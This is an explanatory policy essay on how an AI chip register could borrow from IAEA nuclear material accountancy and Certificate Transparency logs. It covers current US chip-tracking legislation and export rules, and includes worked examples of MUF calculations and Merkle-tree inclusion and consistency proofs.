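# Nuclear material accountancy and transparency logs as models for tracking AI chips

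## The problem of keeping count of AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers designed for drawing images and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010. The American firm Nvidia is the dominant seller. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term only for high-end data-centre chips, which excludes phones, laptops and gaming cards. A leading model often needs thousands of AI chips working together in one large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Each chip is a physical object that can carry its own serial number, so in principle somebody could list them all, with the location and holder of each, but nobody has such a list today.

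The main reason for the United States to keep count of AI chips is export control. It has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have tried to get round the restrictions. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An export licence governs a chip's sale, but the chip lasts for years afterwards. The controls assume an ability to check who uses a chip after it leaves the seller and to notice when it travels on through a third country, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but they provide no way to do either.

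Researchers have a broader motive for counting chips, which is to help govern AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, are hard to copy and share. A government that knows how many chips a company holds can estimate what the company could train. If states ever agree to limit the largest training runs, they will also want some assurance that nobody is secretly assembling a cluster, and an inventory of chips is an obvious first step.

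A count of AI chips is conceivable because a handful of firms dominate their design, their fabrication and the manufacture of the machines that print the circuits. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This concentration is a good argument for recording chips when they are made, but a weaker one for being able to follow them afterwards, because they then pass through server builders, resellers and cloud companies, of which there are many more. The concentration also may not last, and Ansari thinks the period in which governments could exploit it is already getting shorter.

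### Two systems to borrow from

Nuclear material accountancy is the older of the two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from their civilian plants. Each state keeps records of its material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then visit the plants and compare the records with what is there. The agency keeps most of what it learns confidential.

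Certificate Transparency tracks purely digital objects called certificates, which a web browser uses to check that it has reached, for example, a bank's real site and not an impostor's. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 an attacker broke into one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and produced fraudulent certificates for Google's sites among others. Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs of certificates, which anyone can read and which the log's operator cannot rewrite without being detected. The system relies on cryptography and on site owners' ability to search the logs for certificates that should not exist, and it requires no physical inspections.

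A chip register could borrow from either system. Either way, it would begin with a *declaration*, which is an owner's or a state's report about the chips it holds, such as "We have 1,000 chips with these serial numbers at this address on 1 March." Two cryptographic tools can protect a declaration once it is made.

The first tool is the *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one digit in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that has the same hash as the first. An inspector who keeps only the hash of a declaration can therefore check years later whether the declaration she is given is the original.

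A *digital signature* ties a text to whoever issued it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a particular text, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching secret key produced the signature and that the text has not changed since. Unless someone has stolen the secret key, the signer cannot later deny having signed the text. Hashing or signing a declaration does not show that it is true.

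### Three ways a register can mislead

Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys 1,000 AI chips, declares them in March, and in May secretly sells 200 to a buyer the export rules forbid. The register can mislead its readers in three ways.

An *altered record* is an entry that somebody changed, deleted or backdated after it was made. For example, the operator changes the March entry to 800. An inspector who arrives in June finds 800 chips and a matching file, so nothing looks wrong.

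A *false record* is an entry that was untrue from the start or no longer matches the physical facts. Here the operator leaves the file unchanged and keeps declaring 1,000 chips. The March entry is genuine, but it has been wrong since May.

A *missing record* is a chip or transfer that was never entered in the register. Records can be missing even when every entry in the register is authentic and true. For example, the operator might keep all of its 1,000 declared chips, but also receive another 200 through a reseller and sell them on without declaring the chips or either transfer.

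These three failures need different remedies. Anyone who kept a hash of the March file can use it to expose the edit. The hash cannot reveal the stale entry, because the file never changed, so somebody has to count the chips in the building or find a trustworthy way to check remotely. Counting the declared chips does not reveal the undeclared ones, since all 1,000 declared chips are in place. Finding undeclared chips requires evidence from outside the operator's own records, such as the manufacturer's shipping list. A proposal for a "tamper-proof" register may therefore succeed and still address only the first of the three problems.

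### The registry proposal and what followed

Later proposals for an international chip register build on a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes. They listed an "international AI chip registry" as one of four ways to give governments more visibility into AI development, alongside estimates from public information, compulsory reporting of training compute by cloud providers and developers, and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads. They offered the registry as an illustration and said they disagreed among themselves about which of their mechanisms, if any, were desirable. They also warned that compute governance in general could leak commercial and strategic information, threaten personal privacy and concentrate power, and they advised excluding small-scale computing from it. An appendix compares compute with uranium, so the nuclear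 parallel has been part of the idea since early on.

Later that year, Belfield, one of the paper's primary authors, proposed a treaty that builds on the registry. His "Secure Chips Agreement" is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would let only countries whose AI regulation had passed international inspection import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, then security features on the chips themselves, and finally a link to the inspections of a new International AI Agency. The order resembles nuclear practice, in which record-keeping comes before verification. States would join to get the chips, so the incentive would last only while the agreement's members controlled the supply. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

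Two years later, international compute proposals have made little progress. Ansari's April 2026 review places them "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". It grades 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count computations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A register backed by physical counts has much simpler hardware requirements. It needs an identifier that is hard to copy and a person or device to read it. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA does, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for the register too, and both nuclear material accountancy and transparency logs already follow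 it.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

The nearest thing to a chip register in legislation is an optional clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan and seven co-sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports the vote as 42 to 0.

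Press accounts disagree about what the bill demands. Asianet Newsable, relaying a congressional press release, describes compulsory location verification. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking. The wording that Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), clears this up. It would require every advanced AI chip that leaves the country to have a "chip security mechanism", and the term covers several quite different things:

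- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, by an American company or another entity that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- signals from the chip to a trusted server, which show roughly where it is;
- any other method that the Secretary judges able to show that nobody has diverted the chip.

An audit of this kind is a physical count, similar to a nuclear inspection, while an attestation is a signed declaration. The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so the same law could require audits in one country and only attestations in another.

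As part of the enforcement powers, the Secretary "may" keep a register of covered chips that records each one's location and current end-user, and may require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing them for export to supply the information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the register should be compulsory, since it would help to verify a later treaty as well as to enforce export law. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the June text does make the register optional. The committee's March version called for a final rule that "includes" a requirement to report chips whose location a mechanism fails to confirm, but the June version weakened this to "may include". Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give an operator time to move things before the auditors arrive.

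Even if the Secretary used the power in full, the record would have a large gap, because the June text exempts chips inside the United States. The record would include a chip only once its seller exported it openly, so a chip that a domestic buyer smuggled out would be missing from the start.

The government does not seem to be planning for an inspectorate. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that implementing the bill would take about ten extra staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Any site visits and chip counts would presumably fall to the exporters and their customers.

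Industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Foster has an interest in the bill, the conversations left no written record, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The company's conduct is better evidence that tracking is feasible. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that at the end of November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (firms that rent out AI computing) would have to install Fleet Intelligence,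 its software for locating processors, so that the US government can audit where they are. It also reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent the bill needed, agreed to include it in the final defence package. As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the package's text and neither chamber had voted on it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

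A separate American plan would have gone further towards inspection. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft export rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*). The conditions rose with the number of chips. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through quickly. Operators of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose their business and how they used the equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* adds that they would have had to admit American officials to the site, though its earlier article, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, called the inspections only "potential". Foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed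 assurances from their governments, and orders of 200,000 or more might have required investment in American data centres or security guarantees, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and an official said that it had never been more than a draft.

A narrower rule took effect instead on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a standard measure of chip capacity, added up over a single site or several linked ones. The rule also requires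 licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US and the exporter reports the deal. To apply the threshold, somebody has to add up the chips across the linked sites and work out whose jobs they run.

No international body is publicly known to collect declarations of AI chips and check them against physical counts, and no known public log holds such declarations in a form that would expose tampering. Partial records exist, but they are easy to misread. Licensing files that a House committee chairman released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Treating the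 approvals as deliveries would therefore have overstated the number of chips in China by hundreds of thousands.

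## How nuclear material accountancy works

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium, plutonium and thorium. It begins with a plant's operator recording what comes in, what goes out and what stays. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the practice to financial accounting and stock control, but notes "vast differences" between them. One difference is that a plant can't measure the plutonium in a tank of acid as exactly as a bank can count its cash.

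The legal basis is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards. A 1972 agency document, INFCIRC/153, sets out what the agreement between the state and the agency must contain. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities and requires the state to run a *state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material* (SSAC). The SSAC comprises the operators' record-keeping, the data systems, and the national authority that checks the figures and sends them to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies the SSAC's findings.

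According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Mining and ore milling come before full accounting starts, although states must report some of the trade in their products. A state may withdraw material from the accounting for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, under an arrangement with the agency.

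### The operator's books

The IAEA uses design information from the state to divide each plant into *material balance areas*. A material balance area is a place where the operator can determine how much material crosses the boundary and how much is inside. A large plant may have several, for example one for finished fuel assemblies and another for powder in process. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they require measurements at more boundaries. If a process step involves trade secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it, and inspectors can then concentrate on what enters and leaves.

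The operator takes measurements at *key measurement points*, such as inlets, outlets and stores, and records them by *batch*. A batch is a quantity of material that one set of measurements describes, such as a single fuel assembly, a group of similar drums or a tankful of solution. Each entry identifies the batch and gives the weight of each element in it, with plutonium in grams and natural uranium in kilograms. Shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results support the entry. A code shows whether the operator measured the batch in this area or is relying on someone else's figure.

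Operators also keep operating records, which describe what the plant did. A reactor's records show how much heat it produced, from which an inspector can calculate how much uranium it consumed and how much plutonium it made. An operator who wanted to understate the plutonium would therefore have to falsify two sets of records consistently.

### The three reports

The operator's figures reach the IAEA through the national authority, in three kinds of report for each material balance area:

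- The *inventory change report* lists the batches that entered or left the area, along with other changes such as plutonium production in a reactor. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it.
- The *physical inventory listing* itemises every batch present when the operator took stock.
- The *material balance report* adds up everything since the previous stocktaking and gives the difference between the books and the stock. It is due within 30 days of the stocktaking, with the physical inventory listing attached.

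Under these deadlines, a transfer on 1 March may not be reported until 30 April. For unusual events, such as a possible loss of material, an IAEA guide for states gives a deadline of 72 hours. States must also notify the agency of larger exports in advance.

The shipper and the receiver each report a transfer, so the IAEA can match the two reports. It regularly sends states lists of the shipments and receipts it could not match. It ignores only very small mismatches, below about 16 grams for plutonium. Matching is a good way to find a transfer that one side forgot or concealed, but it cannot reveal one that both sides left out.

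The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) requires the national authority to number all reports from an area consecutively, so a withheld report leaves a gap in the sequence. To correct or delete an entry, the authority has to send a new entry that cites the original's report and line number. If an operator edits its ledger after the report has gone out and doesn't report the change, an inspector who compares the two will see that they differ. This protection depends on a second party keeping a copy and requires no cryptography.

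### Closing the balance

Periodically, and typically once a year, the operator takes a *physical inventory*, which means measuring or estimating everything in the area on a given date. The *book inventory* is what should be there according to the last stocktaking and the recorded changes since. The gap between them is the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = (opening physical inventory + increases − decreases) − closing physical inventory

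Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its book inventory is 520 kg. If the operator finds 517 kg at the end of the year, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A negative MUF would mean the operator had found more than the book inventory.

Some of that gap may have arisen before the plutonium reached the plant. The plant records each delivery at the shipper's figure and then measures it. If the shipper declared 100 kg and the plant measures 99 kg, the *shipper/receiver difference* is 1 kg. The plant subtracts this from its book inventory, which falls to 519 kg, and MUF falls to 2 kg. This separates a disagreement over what arrived from a possible loss inside the plant. The IAEA also adds up these differences over several years, because a run of small shortfalls is more suspicious than a single one.

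The inspectors examine the operator's records, update the book inventory themselves, and check the stock at or just after the operator's stocktaking, measuring a random sample of items. They can then recalculate MUF from their own measurements. They report the verified figure to the state, usually within 60 days of the end of the month in which they checked the stock.

### Why MUF is rarely zero

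The IAEA distinguishes item facilities from bulk handling facilities. In an item facility, such as most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays in intact, identifiable objects. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero there, and a nonzero figure indicates a problem that needs investigation, even if it turns out to be a clerical mistake.

In a bulk handling facility, workers dissolve, blend, press and enrich nuclear material. The material unaccounted for (MUF) would be exactly zero only by coincidence. Scales and laboratory instruments have errors, and a small sample may not represent the whole tank. Some powder sticks to equipment and some liquid stays in pipes, where the operator may only be able to estimate the amount. Scrap and waste are especially hard to measure because the nuclear material is mixed unevenly with other things.

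The IAEA glossary gives the uncertainty that the agency expects when different kinds of plant close a balance. These values date from the 1970s and draw on operating experience. They are standard deviations relative to the quantity of material:

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
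| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

The agency uses such values as a benchmark, and estimates the uncertainty for each plant by combining the errors in its opening stock, increases, decreases and closing stock. It then checks whether measurement error alone could plausibly explain the MUF. If not, the agency investigates the result as a possible anomaly, because a large MUF does not prove theft.

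### How much matters, and how soon

IAEA inspectors gauge losses against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". It differs from a critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for unavoidable losses during manufacture. The quantity component of the agency's inspection goal for a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more between stocktakings.

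The goal also has a timeliness component, which concerns the sudden removal of a significant quantity. How quickly inspectors need to notice depends on the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The quantities and conversion times below are the current values in the 2022 glossary:

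| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
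| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The agency's traditional *timeliness goals* are to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. It now tailors its targets to each state. Accounting reports alone arrive too late to meet a one-month goal, since an inventory change report can take two months. Inspectors therefore have to visit between stocktakings or have equipment on site to monitor the material while they are away.

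### What a large plant can hide in its measurement error

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually. At an uncertainty of 1%, the standard error (σ) of its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg. Even if no plutonium is missing, MUF will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

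The inspectors have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.645σ, or about 132 kg, because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. Now suppose that somebody removes exactly 132 kg. MUF will centre on the threshold, and measurement error is as likely to push it below as above, so the inspectors will miss half of such thefts. To have a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

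detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ = 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. A thief who took a single significant quantity would shift MUF by only a tenth of a standard error and raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. The IAEA glossary mentions a false-alarm rate of 1% as typical. At that rate, the detectable loss rises to about 4σ, or roughly 320 kg.

Better instruments would help, but the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03% to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence as in the calculation above. The difficulty comes from the amount of material the plant handles. A laboratory that handles 80 kg a year with the same 1% uncertainty could detect a loss of 2.6 kg, well below a significant quantity.

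A plant can also close its balance more often. In *near real time accountancy*, the operator continually updates detailed figures and shares them with the IAEA, so both can draw up balances between the annual stocktakings. If the plant in the example closed its books every month, and the 1% applied to each month's 667 kg, σ would be about 6.7 kg and the detectable loss about 22 kg. The operator would also have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks every month, and this calculation leaves out the errors in those estimates.

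Monthly balances are much better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. A thief who takes less than a kilogram a month stays far below the monthly threshold, so inspectors also have to check the running total. Whether the total helps depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out, and over twelve months they would give a standard error of about 23 kg. Systematic errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high, add up from month to month, and if all the error were systematic, the standard error for the year would be back at 80 kg.

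### Stealing with the books in order

The IAEA names several ways to conceal a theft in the accounts. In one, *diversion into MUF*, the diverter takes some material and reports the remaining stock truthfully, so the shortage appears openly as part of MUF. The diverter relies on σ being large enough that nobody can tell the theft from ordinary error. A tamper-proof ledger or a more honest declaration would not help, because the records are already accurate.

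In *diversion into D*, the diverter removes material from some containers but falsely declares them still full. The books balance, so the MUF test doesn't detect the loss. D is the difference between the operator's values and the inspectors', and inspectors can find it only by measuring the affected containers. If the diverter takes a little from many containers, inspectors need precise measurements. If the diverter empties a few, inspectors need to check enough containers to come across one of them.

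The operator can also falsify the reported changes in inventory. For example, it might overstate how much plutonium went into the waste to reduce MUF to whatever figure it wanted. Inspectors call unverified entries of this kind "MUF tuners". A small MUF is therefore only as reassuring as the measurements behind it, and a bulk plant that reported zero every year would deserve a closer look.

All of these schemes start with material that was once recorded in the accounts. Inspectors need other methods to find material that a state never declared.

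### Two plants whose figures did not add up

Plutonium can go missing from the accounts without leaving the building. At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium dust built up inside the sealed glove boxes in which workers handled the material. By 1994 the commonly quoted amount was about 70 kg, or nearly nine significant quantities. The operator maintained that all of it was still in the plant, but it was difficult to measure accurately in place. The operator eventually recovered most of it by dismantling and cleaning equipment. The operator's explanation held up, but for years no one could have told from the accounts whether the plutonium was stuck in the equipment or several bombs' worth had been diverted.

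The second case is THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In April 2005 staff found that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a concrete cell that nobody could enter. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, and the leak had probably begun the year before. The pipe led to the tank where the plant first measured incoming plutonium, so the loss appeared as a growing difference between the amount the fuel should have contained and the amount that reached the tank. This discrepancy helped prompt the camera inspection that found the leak, but only after far more than one significant quantity had leaked over a period of months.

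Neither case involved theft, but both are useful tests of accountancy because the books show only that material is not where it should be, and someone then has to find out why. That required better measurement inside the equipment at Tokai and an inspection of the cell at THORP.

### Seals and cameras

Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow and expensive, and would expose inspectors to radiation. The IAEA therefore uses *containment and surveillance* so it can keep relying on earlier measurements. Containment means walls, containers and other structures that prevent anyone from reaching the material undetected. Surveillance means observation, usually by camera. Together they give inspectors *continuity of knowledge*, meaning grounds to believe that an item they measured earlier is still the same item with the same contents.

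A seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened a container, so it does not have to be strong. The simpler kind has no electronics. It closes a loop of metal wire or optical fibre and carries a unique number and distinctive markings that make it hard to replace with a copy. An electronic seal continuously monitors its loop, logs each opening and closing, and uses cryptography to protect its identity and data. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could cut through the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

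Seals can save inspectors a lot of work at reactors. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, so the fuel in the core may be inaccessible during an annual stocktaking. If the core has been sealed since the previous check, inspectors verify the rest of the fuel and wait to check the core until it is next open. They can also seal material they have not yet measured, to keep it in place until they have time to measure it.

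Cameras and radiation detectors can monitor places that material has to pass through. A detector at a gateway can confirm that used fuel passed through, and counters at some reactors register each fuel bundle as it comes out. Where the state agrees, the equipment sends its data directly to the IAEA, along with status information that can reveal a fault or tampering. Direct transmission is one way to meet a timeliness goal when monthly reports are too slow.

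The IAEA treats these measures as complements to the accounts. A broken seal might mean theft or an accident, such as a forklift hitting it, so inspectors measure the material again to find out. An intact seal shows only that the contents have not changed since somebody attached it. If the drum was already half empty and nobody checked, the seal will not reveal the error.

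## How a public append-only log works and what tampering it reveals

People can add entries to an *append-only log*, but nobody can remove or change one without leaving signs that a careful reader can find. A seal on a drum of uranium reveals tampering in roughly the same way. Certificate Transparency consists of such logs, and the DigiNotar break-in of 2011 shows why its designers wanted them.

DigiNotar kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder took over, and somebody tampered with them. *Black Tulip*, the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), identified 531 rogue certificates but could not call the list complete, because a certificate's absence from the logs no longer proved that it had never been issued. Outsiders had no list at all. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but it missed one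 for Google's sites, which came to light on 28 August when somebody posted it publicly. By then attackers had used it for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

A public log keeps a copy of the record outside the issuer's control. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), or RFC 6962, set out the original design, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), or RFC 9162, revised it. The revision notes that the same method could log any kind of data, given a rule about what to admit. It could therefore log declarations of AI chips.

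### Submission and the signed promise

A certificate authority normally submits a draft certificate to a log before issuing the final one. The log's server checks that the draft's signature traces back to an authority on the log's published list. This keeps out junk and shows who is responsible for each entry. The server does not check whether the authority should issue the certificate. A chip log could likewise accept only declarations signed by registered manufacturers, dealers and data-centre operators. This would identify the author of a false declaration but not keep the declaration out.

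The server then returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*. This is usually 24 hours, according to Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025). The authority builds the promise into the finished certificate, where browsers look for it. Many browsers reject a certificate without promises from at least two logs, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. To hide a certificate from its rightful owner, an authority would therefore need help from more than one log operator.

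If the entry never appears in the log, anyone who has the operator's signed promise to add it can use the signature as evidence that the operator broke the promise.

### A tree of eight chip records

Suppose a log holds eight records about four AI chips, A to D. The last column gives a made-up three-digit hash for each record. Real logs use SHA-256, a hash function that produces 32-byte hashes.

| No. | Record | Hash |
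|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manufacturer makes chip A | 214 |
| 2 | The manufacturer makes chip B | 857 |
| 3 | The manufacturer sells chip A to an operator in Malaysia | 390 |
| 4 | The manufacturer sells chip B to a reseller in Singapore | 645 |
| 5 | The manufacturer makes chip C | 128 |
| 6 | The reseller sells chip B to the Malaysian operator | 973 |
| 7 | The manufacturer sells chip C to the Malaysian operator | 506 |
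| 8 | The manufacturer makes chip D | 742 |

The log's software sums up the list by joining neighbouring hashes in pairs, then joining the results in pairs, until one hash is left. The outcome is a *Merkle tree*. For an example that a reader can check by hand, let the rule for joining be: multiply the left hash by 3 and the right hash by 7, add the two, and keep the last three digits. Records 1 and 2 give 3 × 214 + 7 × 857 = 6,641, so their joint hash is 641. The whole tree looks like this, with record 1 on the left and record 8 on the right:

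```
                     137
                /           \
         718                     569
       /     \                 /     \
   641         685         195         712
  /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
214   857   390   645   128   973   506   742
```

The top hash, 137, depends on every record below it. The operator signs it together with the number of entries and the time to produce the *tree head*. With eight records the tree is symmetrical, but the method works for any number. The software splits the list at the largest power of two below the total, so seven records would form a group of four and a group of three.

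The multiplication rule is far too weak for real use, because a cheat could work backwards to a false record that gives the same top hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256. Real logs also add one marker byte in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of joined hashes, which stops anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as a record.

### Proving that one record is in the log

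The Malaysian operator wants to show a customs officer that record 3 is in the log. The officer already has the signed tree head, 137. The operator gives her record 3 and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of just three hashes: 645, 641 and 569. She hashes the record herself, gets 390, and works upwards:

1. 390 and 645 give 685.
2. 641 and 685 give 718.
3. 718 and 569 give 137.

The result matches the tree head, so the record is in the log. She did not have to read the other seven records. She also did not have to trust whoever sent the three hashes, because wrong ones would have produced a different top hash.

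Proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. A tree with 24 levels of joining can hold 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, records, so proving that any one of ten million chip records is in the log takes at most 24 hashes. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 768 bytes, less than half a page of plain text.

### Telling growth from tampering

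Suppose the Malaysian operator has secretly sold chip A to a forbidden buyer and wants the log to show that another company bought it from the manufacturer. Somebody edits record 3, and its hash changes from 390 to, say, 402. The joint hash of records 3 and 4 then changes from 685 to 721, the hash of the first four records from 718 to 970, and the top hash from 137 to 893. Anyone who saved the old tree head for eight records can see that its top hash differs from the new one.

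The top hash also changes whenever someone adds a legitimate entry, so readers use a *consistency proof* to distinguish additions from tampering. Suppose a government saved the tree head when the log had six records. Its top hash was 519, which comes from joining 718 (records 1 to 4) with 195 (records 5 and 6). The government later receives the tree head for eight records, whose top hash is 137, and asks for a consistency proof. The server sends 718, 195 and 712 (records 7 and 8). The government first joins 718 and 195 to get 519, the hash it saved. It then joins 195 and 712 to get 569, and joins 718 and 569 to get 137, the new top hash. The same two hashes cover the first six records in both trees, so nobody has changed those records.

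After the edit, the first four records hash to 970. Joining 970 with 195 gives 275, which does not match the saved 519. With SHA-256, the operator has no practical way to find a set of hashes that fits both tree heads. For ten million records, a consistency proof has at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

### Monitors

An officer with a tree head can check a record that somebody shows her, but finding any other record requires reading the log. A *monitor* is anyone who reads the log to look for entries that should not be there. RFC 9162 (Laurie et al.) describes the routine. The monitor downloads the tree head, checks its signature, downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree and confirms that the top hash matches the one in the tree head. After that it fetches only new entries, and checks each time that the new tree extends the old one. It also picks out the entries it is watching for, such as certificates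 for a particular bank's website.

A monitor may see a new certificate late because the operator can take up to one merge delay to add an entry and can hand out a tree head up to one merge delay old. The merge delay is usually 24 hours, so somebody could use a bad certificate for up to two days before any monitor could see it.

### Three ways to alter the history

Suppose the Singapore reseller wants record 6 to disappear. If the log accepts only signed entries, deleting the record is easier than editing it, because an edited entry needs a new signature from the company that submitted it. The log operator removes record 6 and rebuilds the tree. Any reader who saved a tree head that covered record 6 will detect the change at the next check, because the operator cannot produce a valid consistency proof. The reader then has two contradictory tree heads, both signed by the operator. These show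 that the history changed, but not which record is gone. Identifying it requires an earlier copy of the entries, which many monitors keep.

However, if the operator drops the record before issuing any tree head that covers it, every consistency proof will pass. The only evidence is then the signed promise, and only someone who has it can request an inclusion proof and show that none exists. A reseller that submitted the record itself and now wants it gone can discard the promise, leaving readers of the log with no sign that the transfer was ever entered.

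**A backdated sale.** The American licensing rule for chips bound for certain data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. A dealer that sold chips on 25 November might want to claim it sold them on 10 November. If the log already has an entry with the true date, saved tree heads will expose any change to it. If the dealer made no entry at the time, it can add one dated 10 November. No proof will fail, because the entry was false when it was added and hasn't been changed since, but the log's own timestamp will show that it arrived at least two weeks after the supposed sale. A rule requiring parties to log sales within a day would make such a late entry suspicious.

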